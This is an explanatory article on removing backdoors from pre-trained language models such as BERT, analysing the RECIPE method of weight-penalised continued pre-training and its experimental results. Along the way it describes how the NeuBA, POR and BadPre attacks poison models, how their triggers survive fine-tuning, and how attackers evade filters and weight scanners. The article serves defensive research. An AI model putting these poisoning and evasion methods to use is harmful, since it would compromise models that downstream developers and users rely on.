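# Removing backdoors from pre-trained language models through continued pre-training with regularisation

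## Backdoors in pre-trained language models and how their removal is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker implants it during training, for instance with poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and then publishes the model. Developers routinely build on models that others have trained, so one poisoned model can carry its backdoor into many products.

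Removing a backdoor means changing the model's weights so that the trigger stops working but the model keeps its useful abilities. One way to attempt this is continued pre-training, which trains the finished model further on plain text with its original training objective. *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced RECIPE, a method that combines continued pre-training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

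### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns general patterns of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. The text itself supplies the exercises. In masked-word prediction, the objective behind Google's BERT, the training program hides some of the words in a passage and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. In next-word prediction, the objective behind GPT-2 and the generative models that followed it, the model predicts each word from the words before it. (Strictly, both work on tokens, which may be pieces of words.)

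Fine-tuning adapts a pre-trained model to a particular task, using far less data than pre-training. For a classification task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, the developer adds a small classification layer with random starting weights on top of the pre-trained model and trains both on labelled examples. The pre-trained model turns each input into a vector of numbers, called the output representation, and the new layer turns that vector into a label.

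### The defender's position

Zhu and colleagues assume that the defenders are the maintainers of a platform where people share models, such as Hugging Face. Someone uploads a set of weights, and the maintainers want to clean it once, before anyone downloads it. They know neither the trigger nor the tasks for which users will later fine-tune the model. They have plain text but lack the labelled examples from those tasks that most earlier removal methods needed.

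They also do not know whether the upload contains a backdoor. A treatment for general use must therefore do little harm to a clean model and leave a poisoned one usable for every later task.

The threat is practical. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) uploaded openly labelled backdoored models to Hugging Face, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious. They also pointed out that an attacker could attract users with a model for a specialised field or a new architecture. The defender may then have only the received weights, with no trusted copy from before the poisoning for comparison.

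### Three attacks that carry over to any task

An attacker who poisons a pre-trained model similarly lacks information, since the labels of the later task do not exist yet. A task-agnostic backdoor avoids this problem by tampering with the model's general-purpose output, which every later task will use. Zhu and colleagues tested RECIPE on three such attacks, NeuBA, POR and BadPre.

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the NeuBA attack. The attacker continues ordinary pre-training on clean text and adds a second loss. This loss uses a copy of each clean passage with a trigger inserted, and pushes the copy's output representation towards a fixed vector, regardless of the rest of the passage. Each trigger has its own vector. For BERT, the triggers were six mathematical symbols, including "≈" and "⊗". After a user adds a classification layer, inputs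 with the same trigger give that layer the same vector and therefore receive the same label.

POR, short for "predefined output representation", ties triggers to vectors in the same way but protects the model's normal behaviour differently. Shen and colleagues start with two copies of a clean model and freeze one as a reference. On clean text, they train the other copy to match the reference at every token. On text with a trigger, they train it to match the reference at every token except the special one whose vector BERT classifiers take as input, and to move that vector towards the chosen target.

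They also chose the target vectors to reach different labels. A linear classification layer computes W·V + B from a vector V. Reversing the sign of V reverses the sign of W·V, so opposite vectors tend to produce opposite labels. Eight triggers, tied to vectors built from blocks of +1 and −1 in every combination, reached on average 95% of the four labels in AG News, a news-topic dataset.

Neither attack fixes in advance which label a trigger will produce. Zhang and colleagues found that the label changed with the random starting weights of the classification layer. The attacker therefore has to try the triggers on the finished system until one produces the label they want, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes.

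*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that has no target vectors. The attacker inserts a rare letter string such as "cf" or "mn" into training passages and replaces the correct answers to the masked-word exercises with random words. A model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned passages predicts well unless a trigger appears, in which case it produces a faulty representation. On SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, a classifier built on the poisoned BERT scored 51% on inputs with a trigger, compared with 92% for one built on a clean BERT.

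*UOR* (2023) distinguishes BadPre from NeuBA and POR because BadPre disrupts predictions in general and does not steer them to a label. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that BadPre could force a particular label on nearly all triggered inputs in their tests. The two descriptions are compatible, because a classifier that gives every triggered sentence the same label is right about half the time on a balanced two-class test, and it also lets the attacker force that label on any sentence by adding the trigger.

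### Why the backdoors survive fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes all the weights but only slightly, and because, if the trigger never occurs in the fine-tuning data, nothing in that data contradicts the link between trigger and vector. They tested this on BERT with triggers of varying rarity. Triggers that did occur in the fine-tuning data became much less effective, with success rates below 20% on a spam-detection dataset, while triggers less similar to anything in the data remained more effective. Chen and colleagues chose low-frequency triggers for BadPre for the same reason.

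The results for POR do not fully fit this account. Shen and colleagues used common words as triggers and counted how many copies they had to insert to change a prediction. "The" occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data but needed only 1.72 insertions on average, fewer than "useful", which occurred 128 times. Only words that mattered to the task lost their effect. After fine-tuning on product reviews, "great" needed 8.4 insertions and "bad" needed 14.8.

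The backdoor may have survived fine-tuning partly because a few occurrences of "the" did not activate it. The poisoned passages contained five inserted copies of the trigger, and if ordinary sentences seldom activated the backdoor, fine-tuning on them had little to correct. Rarity therefore helps a trigger survive but is not required.

The amount of fine-tuning data also matters, and enough clean data can evidently erase a backdoor of this kind. Most POR triggers kept working until the data reached about 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. But most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues looked up on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples, so fine-tuning usually uses too little data to erase the backdoor.

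They also found that the backdoor lay in the layers that process the words, not in the stored vector for the trigger. When they replaced the poisoned model's word vectors with those of a clean model, triggered text still produced the malicious output. Replacing suspicious word vectors would therefore not have removed the backdoor.

### Clean accuracy and attack success

Researchers judge a removal method by fine-tuning the treated model, then measuring its clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. ASR measures how much of the backdoor remains.

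To measure a trigger's attack success rate (ASR), Zhu and colleagues choose a label C, insert the trigger into every test input whose true label is not C, and calculate the share that the model classifies as C. They repeat this for each label and use the highest share as the ASR, since an attacker would exploit the label that works best. When there are several triggers, they report the average of their ASRs (AASR) and the maximum (MASR). If one trigger has an ASR of 97% and another 61%, the AASR is 79% and the MASR is 97%.

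The average and maximum attack success rates can differ widely. When Shen and colleagues tested the released NeuBA model with a single trigger at the start of each text, the six triggers had an average success rate of 31%, but one succeeded 98.7% of the time. An attacker needs only one working trigger, so the maximum (MASR) is a safer measure of whether a backdoor is gone.

A low ASR needs careful interpretation because the measure does not fall to zero even when a model has no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues note that even a good model misclassifies some clean inputs, and the ASR includes those errors as successful attacks. For example, a two-class review classifier that has never contained a backdoor, with 90% clean accuracy and errors spread evenly over both classes, would label about 10% of negative reviews as positive. Inserting a meaningless word into those reviews would not change that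 rate, so the model's ASR would be about 10%.

This floor depends on the task and on the kind of errors:

- With errors of 6% on one class and 14% on the other, and equal numbers of test inputs in each, accuracy is still 90%, but the ASR is 14%, because the measure keeps the worse label.
- With four classes and 90% accuracy, evenly spread errors divide among three wrong labels, and the floor drops to about 3.3%.
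- A removal method that damages the model raises the floor. At 80% accuracy a two-class model with even errors shows an ASR of 20% without any backdoor.

In the best-known RECIPE result, Zhu and colleagues report that the method cut the MASR of a NeuBA-poisoned BERT, averaged over SST-2, AG News and the hate-speech dataset HSOL, from 99.88% to 8.10%. Most of the remaining 8.10% could be ordinary error. If errors were evenly spread, and HSOL were a two-way choice, the clean accuracies after treatment would imply that ordinary error alone produces a MASR of at least roughly 9.9%, 3.3% and 4.5% on the three datasets, or 5.9% on average. This is an estimate, because the paper reports only accuracy for never-poisoned models. Inserting the same triggers into the inputs of a clean model would test it directly.

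For models that write text, ASR is defined differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the degree to which the output for triggered inputs matches or contains the attacker's chosen answer. The floor, which is the ASR of a clean model, then depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. A clean model will almost never produce an odd fixed phrase by chance, but it may well give an occasional insult or harmful answer.

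Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the trigger. Experimenters know it because they planted the backdoor or got the model from those who did. The defending platform does not know the trigger, so it can measure only clean accuracy on tasks it chooses. It has to assume, based on experiments on other models, that the ASR has fallen.

### Removal, detection and filtering

Removal is one of several defences, and evidence that one defence works does not show that another does. Cheng and colleagues distinguish defences that inspect inputs from those that inspect models. They divide model inspection into purification, which alters the weights, and diagnosis, which only establishes whether a backdoor is present.

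Filtering tries to keep triggers from reaching the model and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. ONION, a filter that Chen and colleagues tried against BadPre, deletes words whose removal greatly lowers a sentence's perplexity under GPT-2. It restored accuracy when each input contained one trigger, but it usually failed when two triggers were side by side, because deleting either one left the perplexity about as high. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), none of the prompt scanners tested reliably caught the triggers. The best result came from a gibberish detector, which flagged 70% of prompts containing look-alike characters, and inserted words went almost undetected. A model-sharing platform could not rely on filtering even if the filters worked, because it does not control what users type into the models they download.

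Detection has made more progress. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised poisoned examples flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. The scanner starts by letting the model generate text freely until traces of the trigger appear, which does not suit every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a case in which only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method recovered none of 16 when the attacker froze part of the network during poisoning and then filled that part to mislead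 the scan.

Detecting a backdoor gives the platform a reason to reject or repair a model, but does not repair it. Even a precise view of the trigger inside the network may not show what to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German on a trigger, using internal features, which are directions in the model's activity that a separate tool extracts. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing it required disabling features in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer. Continued pre-training does not require the defender to identify these features. It also does not require a detector, because the defender can apply it to every model that arrives.

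## How regularised continued pre-training removes a backdoor

Training on clean text alone does little to change the weights behind a backdoor, because those weights hardly affect the loss when no trigger is present. RECIPE therefore adds a penalty that shrinks weights whether or not they affect the loss on that text.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

The usual explanation comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), who studied networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs in *Fine-Pruning*. Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function called ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active on an input if its output is above zero, and dormant otherwise. In these networks, triggers activated neurons that were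 dormant on clean inputs.

The consequence for training follows from the chain rule. Training moves each weight against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a neuron with inputs x, weights w, bias b and output a = φ(w·x + b), the gradient is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(w·x + b) · x

When a ReLU neuron is dormant, the slope φ′ is zero, so the gradients of its incoming weights are zero. The gradients of its outgoing weights are proportional to its output a, so they are zero too. If a backdoor neuron is dormant on every clean input, clean training changes neither the weights that detect the trigger nor the weights that pass the signal on.

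The experiments support this only in part. Fine-tuning on clean data cut attack success from 77% to 43.5% in the speech network and from 99.1% to 92.1% in the traffic-sign network, but from 100% to zero in the face network. Liu and colleagues also built networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Fine-tuning should work better on these networks, because clean data produces gradients for the shared neurons. It did for traffic signs, where attack success fell from 90% to 42%, but attack success in the speech network was still 52% after fine-tuning.

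Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the gradients while fine-tuning a backdoored image classifier for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on 5% of the clean training set. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were very small for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and were not clearly different for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. Their explanation is that the model already fits the clean data, so fine-tuning changes its weights little. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, similarly observed that fine-tuning often gets trapped in a region of low loss.

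Language models also differ in their activation function. BERT's default is GELU, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and GELU has no completely flat section where a neuron is switched off. When a neuron's total input is −3, the slope is about −0.01, and just below zero it is close to 0.5. So a backdoor neuron in BERT that is dormant on clean text will usually still receive a small gradient. But that gradient reflects the neuron's slight effect on ordinary predictions, and need not point towards disabling the trigger.

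One remedy is to make the backdoor neurons affect the loss. During fine-tuning, *BAN* (2024) adds neuron noise chosen to cause errors and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. This requires labelled examples, which the platform in RECIPE's setting does not have.

### Which neurons a trigger activates in BERT

Before designing RECIPE, Zhu and colleagues checked whether triggers activate separate neurons in BERT as well. BERT has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The first layer of each feed-forward network, called the intermediate dense layer, has 3,072 neurons, so the 12 blocks have 36,864 of these neurons in total.

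They recorded the outputs of these neurons at the special first token, which BERT classifiers rely on, and counted a neuron as activated if its output after the activation function was above zero. They compared clean inputs with copies containing a trigger, such as "cf" for POR or "≈" for NeuBA. The overlap ratio is the number of neurons that both kinds of input activate divided by the number that the triggered inputs activate.

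The ratio was high in a clean BERT, where adding one odd word changes little. It was low in the poisoned models, and it rose again after treatment with RECIPE. Zhu and colleagues also counted the neurons that only triggered inputs activated, before and after treatment:

| Attack | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1,455 → 749 | 1,209 → 585 | 1,522 → 241 |
| NeuBA | 2,065 → 1,535 | 1,555 → 486 | 1,633 → 670 |

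Even before treatment, these neurons made up less than 6% of the total. Their number does not reliably indicate whether the backdoor still works. For NeuBA on SST-2, about three quarters of them remained after treatment, but the MASR fell from 100% to 12.28%, not far above the model's ordinary error rate of about 10%. The remaining neurons may respond to the trigger too weakly to matter, or they may respond to any unusual symbol.

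The pilot is also limited because it left out BadPre and took its measurements at the token whose vector POR and NeuBA manipulate, where a large difference is to be expected. The overlap ratio also cannot detect every kind of backdoor. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by changing how strongly a neuron fires. If a trigger only switched neurons off, every neuron active on triggered inputs would also be active on clean ones, and the ratio would be 100%.

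### The loss and its gradient

RECIPE does not try to identify the backdoor neurons. It trains the received model to minimise

L = Σ‖W_i‖ + L_PT

L_PT is the ordinary pre-training loss on clean text. For BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, this is the masked-word loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each hidden word. W_i is the table of weights in layer i, and the sum covers the layers the defender chooses. ‖W_i‖ is the L2 norm of W_i, which usually means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Zhu and colleagues give the two terms equal weight in their main experiments.

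The penalty is smallest when every weight in the chosen layers is zero, so it pulls those weights towards zero. Other methods use clean reference weights as the target, but this penalty includes neither those nor the received weights.

The gradient of the penalty shows how strong the pull is. For one layer, ‖W‖ = (Σw²)^½, and differentiating with respect to a single weight w gives

∂‖W‖/∂w = ½ (Σw²)^(−½) · 2w = w/‖W‖

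The gradient for the whole layer is therefore W/‖W‖. It has the same direction as W and a length of 1, whether the weights are large or small.

Ordinary weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small during training, instead multiplies every weight by (1 − λ) at each step, in addition to the usual update (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017, *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*). Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared norm, ‖W‖², whose gradient is proportional to W. This gradient gets smaller as the weights shrink, so a layer subject only to weight decay shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

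With RECIPE's unsquared norm and a learning rate η, a layer subject only to the penalty changes by

W → W − η·W/‖W‖ = (1 − η/‖W‖)·W

The layer's norm falls by η at every step, so it reaches zero after about ‖W‖/η steps. In effect, this is weight decay at a rate of η/‖W‖, which rises as the norm shrinks.

Both penalties shrink all the weights in a layer by the same proportion under plain gradient descent. Neither affects a backdoor's weights more than the others, so the clean-text loss has to determine which weights are preserved.

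### Why useful weights survive

A simplified model of a single weight shows how this selection can work. Suppose that the received value w₀ is the best one for clean text and that the clean loss rises by (h/2)(w − w₀)² as the weight moves away from it. The number h measures how much the clean task depends on the weight. Let the penalty pull the weight towards zero with strength p·w, where p = 1/‖W‖, and treat p as fixed. The weight comes to rest where the two gradients cancel:

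h(w − w₀) + p·w = 0, so w = w₀ · h/(h + p)

The weight keeps 90% of its value if h is nine times p, and half if h equals p. If the weight has no effect on how the model processes clean text, h is zero and the weight shrinks to zero.

The penalty can work even though, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues found, backdoor neurons and other neurons have similarly small gradients at the start. In a model that already fits the data, a useful weight has almost no gradient because it is near a minimum of the clean loss. Once the penalty moves the weight, the clean loss rises and its gradient pushes the weight back. Moving a weight that serves only the backdoor doesn't change the clean loss, so no gradient opposes the penalty.

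The backdoor can fail before the weights reach zero. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −2 and its weighted inputs add up to 3 when the trigger is present. The total is 1, so the neuron fires. If its weights shrink by 40%, the inputs add up to 1.8 and the total becomes −0.2, so the neuron no longer fires.

Large weights play some part in backdoors. In the image networks that Zhu, Wei and colleagues studied, neurons tied to the backdoor tended to have larger weights than others. But limiting only the most extreme weights is not enough to remove a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues clipped every weight in a BadPre-poisoned BERT to between −1 and 1, the MASR on SST-2 was still 96.59%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.54% to 84.07%.

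The same reasoning suggests two weaknesses. The clean loss protects only the abilities that the clean text exercises, so the penalty could also erode legitimate knowledge that the text doesn't use, such as a specialised vocabulary. And if an attacker places the backdoor in weights that the model uses for ordinary language, the clean loss will help to preserve those weights. Liu and colleagues' networks with shared neurons show that an attacker can do this, at least in image and speech models.

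### What an adaptive optimiser would change

The single-weight model describes where training would eventually settle. RECIPE runs for only a few epochs, so the speed at which weights shrink also matters. That speed depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Zhu and colleagues don't report the optimiser or the learning rate for the cleaning stage. Transformer models such as BERT are normally trained with Adam or a close variant, so the rest of this account infers what would happen under Adam.

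Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

−α · m/(√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. Multiplying all the gradients by a constant changes m and √v equally, so the size of the gradients cancels out. What remains is their consistency. If the gradient keeps the same sign and about the same size, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate at every step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is small compared with √v and the weight moves little.

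If a weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, that gradient is w/‖W‖, which is small but changes slowly and always has the sign of w. Adam would therefore move the weight towards zero by about α per step, however small the gradient is.

Adam shrinks the weights much faster than plain gradient descent would. Each intermediate dense layer in BERT has 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million. A weight of typical size (the root mean square of the layer) has a penalty gradient of one over the square root of that number, which is 1/1,536, or about 0.00065. If the weight is 0.04 and the learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate that Zhu and colleagues use for fine-tuning afterwards, Adam would bring the weight close to zero in about 2,000 steps. Plain gradient descent would remove less than 0.1% of it in the same number of steps. The penalty therefore probably needs an adaptive optimiser to have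 much effect at learning rates usual for BERT.

Adam should also make the treatment more selective. A weight that matters for clean text receives gradients that vary from one batch to the next. If that variation is ten times as large as the pull from the penalty, Adam cuts the average movement due to the pull to about a tenth of the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter describe the same effect for the squared penalty, which under Adam acts less on weights that typically have large gradients. They regarded this as a defect in ordinary training and proposed AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaling and so shrinks all weights at the same rate. But the uneven pull may be an advantage when removing a backdoor.

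A defender therefore cannot reproduce RECIPE just by turning on weight decay in AdamW. In the usual implementation, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would shrink an otherwise unused weight by only about 0.04% over 2,000 steps. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) repeats the general point that weight decay and a squared-norm penalty are not equivalent under Adam.

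Adam complicates Liu and colleagues' explanation too. It still leaves a weight unchanged if the gradient is exactly zero, but it scales up a tiny gradient enough to change the weight. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) describes the direction of each update as depending on the gradient's sign, and its size on the gradient's relative variance. Clean training with Adam could therefore move backdoor weights in BERT noticeably without moving them in a direction that disables the trigger, whereas the penalty supplies a consistent direction.

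### The procedure, step by step

For a poisoned BERT, Zhu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take 20,000 plain texts from BookCorpus, a collection of books.
2. They freeze the whole model except for the weights of the 12 intermediate dense layers. These hold about 28 million of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters.
3. They train those weights on the masked-word loss plus the sum of the 12 layer norms, for between 4 and 10 epochs.
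4. They fine-tune the treated model in the ordinary way, for three epochs on each task, before testing it.

For RoBERTa, the penalty also covers the attention query layers, which help determine what information each token takes from the others, and all the model's parameters can change. The paper does not explain why RoBERTa is treated differently from BERT. BERT's frozen layers cannot adjust when the intermediate layers shrink, but in RoBERTa, layers outside the penalty can grow to compensate. This may help preserve useful abilities, but it also makes a smaller norm in the penalised layers weaker evidence of a real change in what the model computes.

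The number of epochs is harder to justify. Zhu and colleagues trained for 4 epochs against POR, 8 against BadPre and 10 against NeuBA (on both BERT and RoBERTa). A real defender does not know which attack, if any, the model contains, so they could not choose the number this way.

The choice matters because a backdoor can survive if treatment ends too soon. In the BadPre-poisoned BERT, the MASR dropped sharply only at the end of the third epoch. If the optimiser is Adam, the number of steps also limits how far the penalty can move any weight. For illustration, if each step used 32 texts and the learning rate stayed at 2 × 10⁻⁵, 4 epochs could move a weight by at most about 0.05, and 10 epochs by at most about 0.125. A backdoor that relies on larger weights would need longer treatment.

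Zhu and colleagues gave a clean BERT the POR treatment, with 4 epochs, and its accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point on the three datasets. This test does not show how much accuracy it would lose if a platform used 10 epochs for every model. A clean RoBERTa, given the same treatment as the NeuBA-poisoned one, lost 1.65 points on SST-2.

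## What the weight penalty adds to clean training

RECIPE's loss combines the pre-training loss on clean text with a penalty on weight norms. To find out what each term contributes, Zhu and colleagues trained a BadPre-poisoned BERT with each term alone and compared the results with those of the full method. They used poisoned weights that Chen and colleagues released, so Zhu and colleagues did not choose how strong the backdoor was.

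### Each term on its own

After each treatment, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on SST-2 (film-review sentiment), HSOL (hate speech) and AG News (news topics). The table gives clean accuracy, then the MASR, both in percent.

| Treatment | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 / 99.34 | 95.51 / 99.04 | 91.20 / 98.84 |
| Clean text only | 91.76 / 95.49 | 95.15 / 97.83 | 91.29 / 99.18 |
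| Penalty only | 82.59 / 19.85 | 94.51 / 6.58 | 89.12 / 5.82 |
| Both (RECIPE) | 90.12 / 12.72 | 94.99 / 5.29 | 90.03 / 5.32 |

Continued pre-training alone left the backdoor almost intact. The weight penalty alone disabled most of it on all three datasets, but lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by nine points. With both, the attack failed and the model kept most of its accuracy.

On SST-2, the penalty seems to do nearly all of the removal. If errors are evenly spread, the penalty-only model's ordinary mistakes alone would produce an MASR of 17.4%, and its actual MASR is 19.85%, only 2.4 points higher. For the full method, RECIPE, ordinary mistakes would produce 9.9%, and the actual MASR is 12.72%, 2.8 points higher. So the penalty seems to remove the backdoor just as thoroughly without clean text, and RECIPE's MASR is probably lower because the model is more accurate.

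The accuracy of the penalty-only model depends on when training stops, because the penalty alone keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. Zhu and colleagues trained it for the same number of steps as RECIPE. The damage also varied by task, with accuracy falling by one point on HSOL and two on AG News. Single words often identify a hateful post or a news topic, whereas sentiment depends more on how words combine, which may explain why accuracy fell less on these tasks than on sentiment. In any case, accuracy on these two tasks is a poor gauge of harm to the model.

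Severely damaging the model does not by itself disable the backdoor. Clipping extreme weights harmed SST-2 accuracy nearly as much as the penalty alone did, but left the MASR at 96.59%. Most of BERT's weights are far smaller than 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged, while the penalty shrinks every weight in the layers it covers.

The failure of clean text alone may not hold beyond the conditions of this experiment. The experiment used 20,000 texts, whereas Shen and colleagues needed about 512,000 labelled examples to erase POR by fine-tuning. The texts came from BookCorpus, and Chen and colleagues had chosen their triggers because they were rare in that collection. Clean text with more normal uses of "cf" or "mb" might have contradicted the backdoor more often, but Zhu and colleagues did not test other text without the penalty. They also do not say whether most of the model stayed frozen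 in this run, as it does when RECIPE treats BERT. If it did, clean training could change only about a quarter of the weights.

### Penalty strength and length of training

Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by factors from 0.1 to 1.5, where 1 is the standard setting. The floor in this table is again based on the assumption that errors are split evenly between the two classes.

| Factor | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 floor | SST-2 MASR | HSOL MASR | AG News MASR |
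|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.65 | 8.4 | 96.81 | 97.11 | 91.33 |
| 0.5 | 91.32 | 8.7 | 18.26 | 5.29 | 5.47 |
| 1 | 90.12 | 9.9 | 12.72 | 5.29 | 5.32 |
| 1.2 | 89.84 | 10.2 | 12.61 | 5.45 | 5.26 |
| 1.5 | 84.90 | 15.1 | 17.65 | 5.45 | 5.35 |

At 0.1, the penalty removed little more of the backdoor than clean text alone. At 0.5, the backdoor was mostly gone, but the MASR on SST-2 was still almost ten points above the floor. The average over the five triggers (AASR) was 15.27%, three points below the maximum. Ordinary errors should be about equally common whichever meaningless string is inserted, so this gap suggests that part of the backdoor remained. At the standard setting, the gap was only 0.8 points.

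At 1.5 the MASR on SST-2 rose again, but so did the floor, because the model had lost accuracy. The backdoor had not returned.

In practice, a defender would have trouble choosing the penalty factor because, without the trigger, they can measure only clean accuracy. On SST-2, accuracy was highest at a factor of 0.1, where the backdoor survived. A drop in accuracy would help them detect a penalty that is too strong, but not one that is too weak.

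Zhu and colleagues tested no values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the attack could have weakened gradually over that range, even though the change looks abrupt. Their measurements over time are better evidence of a sudden failure. They saved the model after epochs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 of the treatment and fine-tuned each copy on SST-2 and AG News. Clean accuracy was stable throughout, but the MASR fell sharply at the end of the third epoch. One would expect this if steadily shrinking weights eventually leave the trigger-detecting neurons below their firing threshold.

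The two sets of results are consistent if removing the backdoor depends on the product of penalty strength and training time. At full strength, the backdoor failed between the second and third epochs. If every run in the sweep lasted the standard eight epochs, a factor of 0.5 was equivalent to four epochs at full strength, which was enough, and a factor of 0.1 was equivalent to only 0.8 epochs, which was too little. The weakest penalty would then have needed 20 to 30 epochs. It might also never succeed, because the clean loss could stop the weights from shrinking before the backdoor fails. A longer run at 0.1 would distinguish these possibilities.

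The failure with the penalty at 0.1 also suggests that clean text affects the backdoor's weights. Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so if the penalty were a weight's only source of gradient, Adam would shrink that weight as fast at 0.1 as at 1. If Zhu and colleagues used Adam, the clean text must have produced gradients that outweighed the weaker penalty on at least some of the weights the backdoor needs.

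### How much clean text the method needs

The full method needs little text. Zhu and colleagues repeated the BadPre treatment on SST-2 with smaller samples from BookCorpus, averaging three runs for each sample size of 500 or less. The last row is the penalty-only result from above.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | Floor | MASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 90.12 | 9.9 | 12.72 |
| 1,000 | 90.12 | 9.9 | 16.50 |
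| 500 | 89.93 | 10.1 | 12.62 |
| 50 | 89.16 | 10.8 | 14.86 |
| 10 | 87.54 | 12.5 | 20.27 |
| 5 | 86.22 | 13.8 | 22.64 |
| 0 | 82.59 | 17.4 | 19.85 |

Five clean texts prevented nearly half as much accuracy loss as the clean text in the full method, and 50 prevented almost nine-tenths as much. Five texts can teach BERT very little about language, so their main effect must be to preserve what the model already knows, by opposing the penalty on weights it uses for ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues say the clean text both retains and replenishes the model's knowledge, and these results mostly support retention.

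The effect on the backdoor is less clear. The MASR was lower with 500 texts than with 1,000, so differences of about four points may be due to chance. With 10 or 5 texts, the MASR was eight or nine points above the floor, a larger gap than with no text. Some of the backdoor may have survived, or the damaged models may have made more errors on one class than on the other.

The SST-2 results also don't show the full effect of using fewer texts. On HSOL, the MASR was 5.29% with 20,000 texts. With 1,000 texts it was 14.27%, and the average over the triggers was 9.72%, so at least one trigger probably still had some effect. On AG News, the MASR with 1,000 texts was 6.26%, close to the result with the full sample.

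Less text does not necessarily mean less training. Eight passes through five texts would give at most 40 updates, and at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ Adam could move a weight by only about 0.0008. That is too little to explain the fall in attack success, so Zhu and colleagues must have repeated the smallest samples many more times or used a much higher learning rate.

The source of the text made little difference, so a defender does not need the model's original training data. BERT's original training data included BookCorpus, so Zhu and colleagues also tried 20,000 texts from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2. With WebText, the MASR was 12.50% on SST-2, 7.46% on HSOL and 5.32% on AG News, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with BookCorpus on all three.

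However, both collections are in general English and all three tests are English classification tasks, so they would not reveal a loss of specialised knowledge or of other languages.

### The cost to a model that was never poisoned

In Zhu and colleagues' tests on clean models, the four-epoch treatment lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.11 points on SST-2, 0.20 on HSOL and 0.50 on AG News. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 1.65 points on SST-2 and 0.61 on AG News, but rose by 0.08 on HSOL.

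The eight-epoch treatment against BadPre would probably lower a clean BERT's scores more. The poisoned BERT lost 1.42 points on SST-2, 0.52 on HSOL and 1.17 on AG News under that treatment. Those losses are only a rough guide, because a clean model may respond differently.

Zhu and colleagues say the losses are small because clean models also benefit from continued pre-training. They did not run either term alone on a clean model, so this explanation is untested. In the poisoned BERT, continued pre-training alone raised SST-2 accuracy by 0.22 points. The test set has 1,821 sentences, according to Zhang and colleagues, so about four more sentences were classified correctly.

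Accuracy after fine-tuning can also understate the damage from treatment, because fine-tuning can repair some of it. Even the penalty-only model reached 94.51% on HSOL. Comparing the model's masked-word loss before and after treatment would show more directly what it had lost, as would testing it on tasks that depend on less common knowledge.

### How much of the remaining attack success is ordinary error

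The floors above are estimates, but other experiments measured how clean models respond to triggers. In Chen and colleagues' tests on SST-2, BadPre's letter-string triggers did not lower the score of a classifier built on a clean BERT. It scored 92.20% with the triggers and 91.74% without them.

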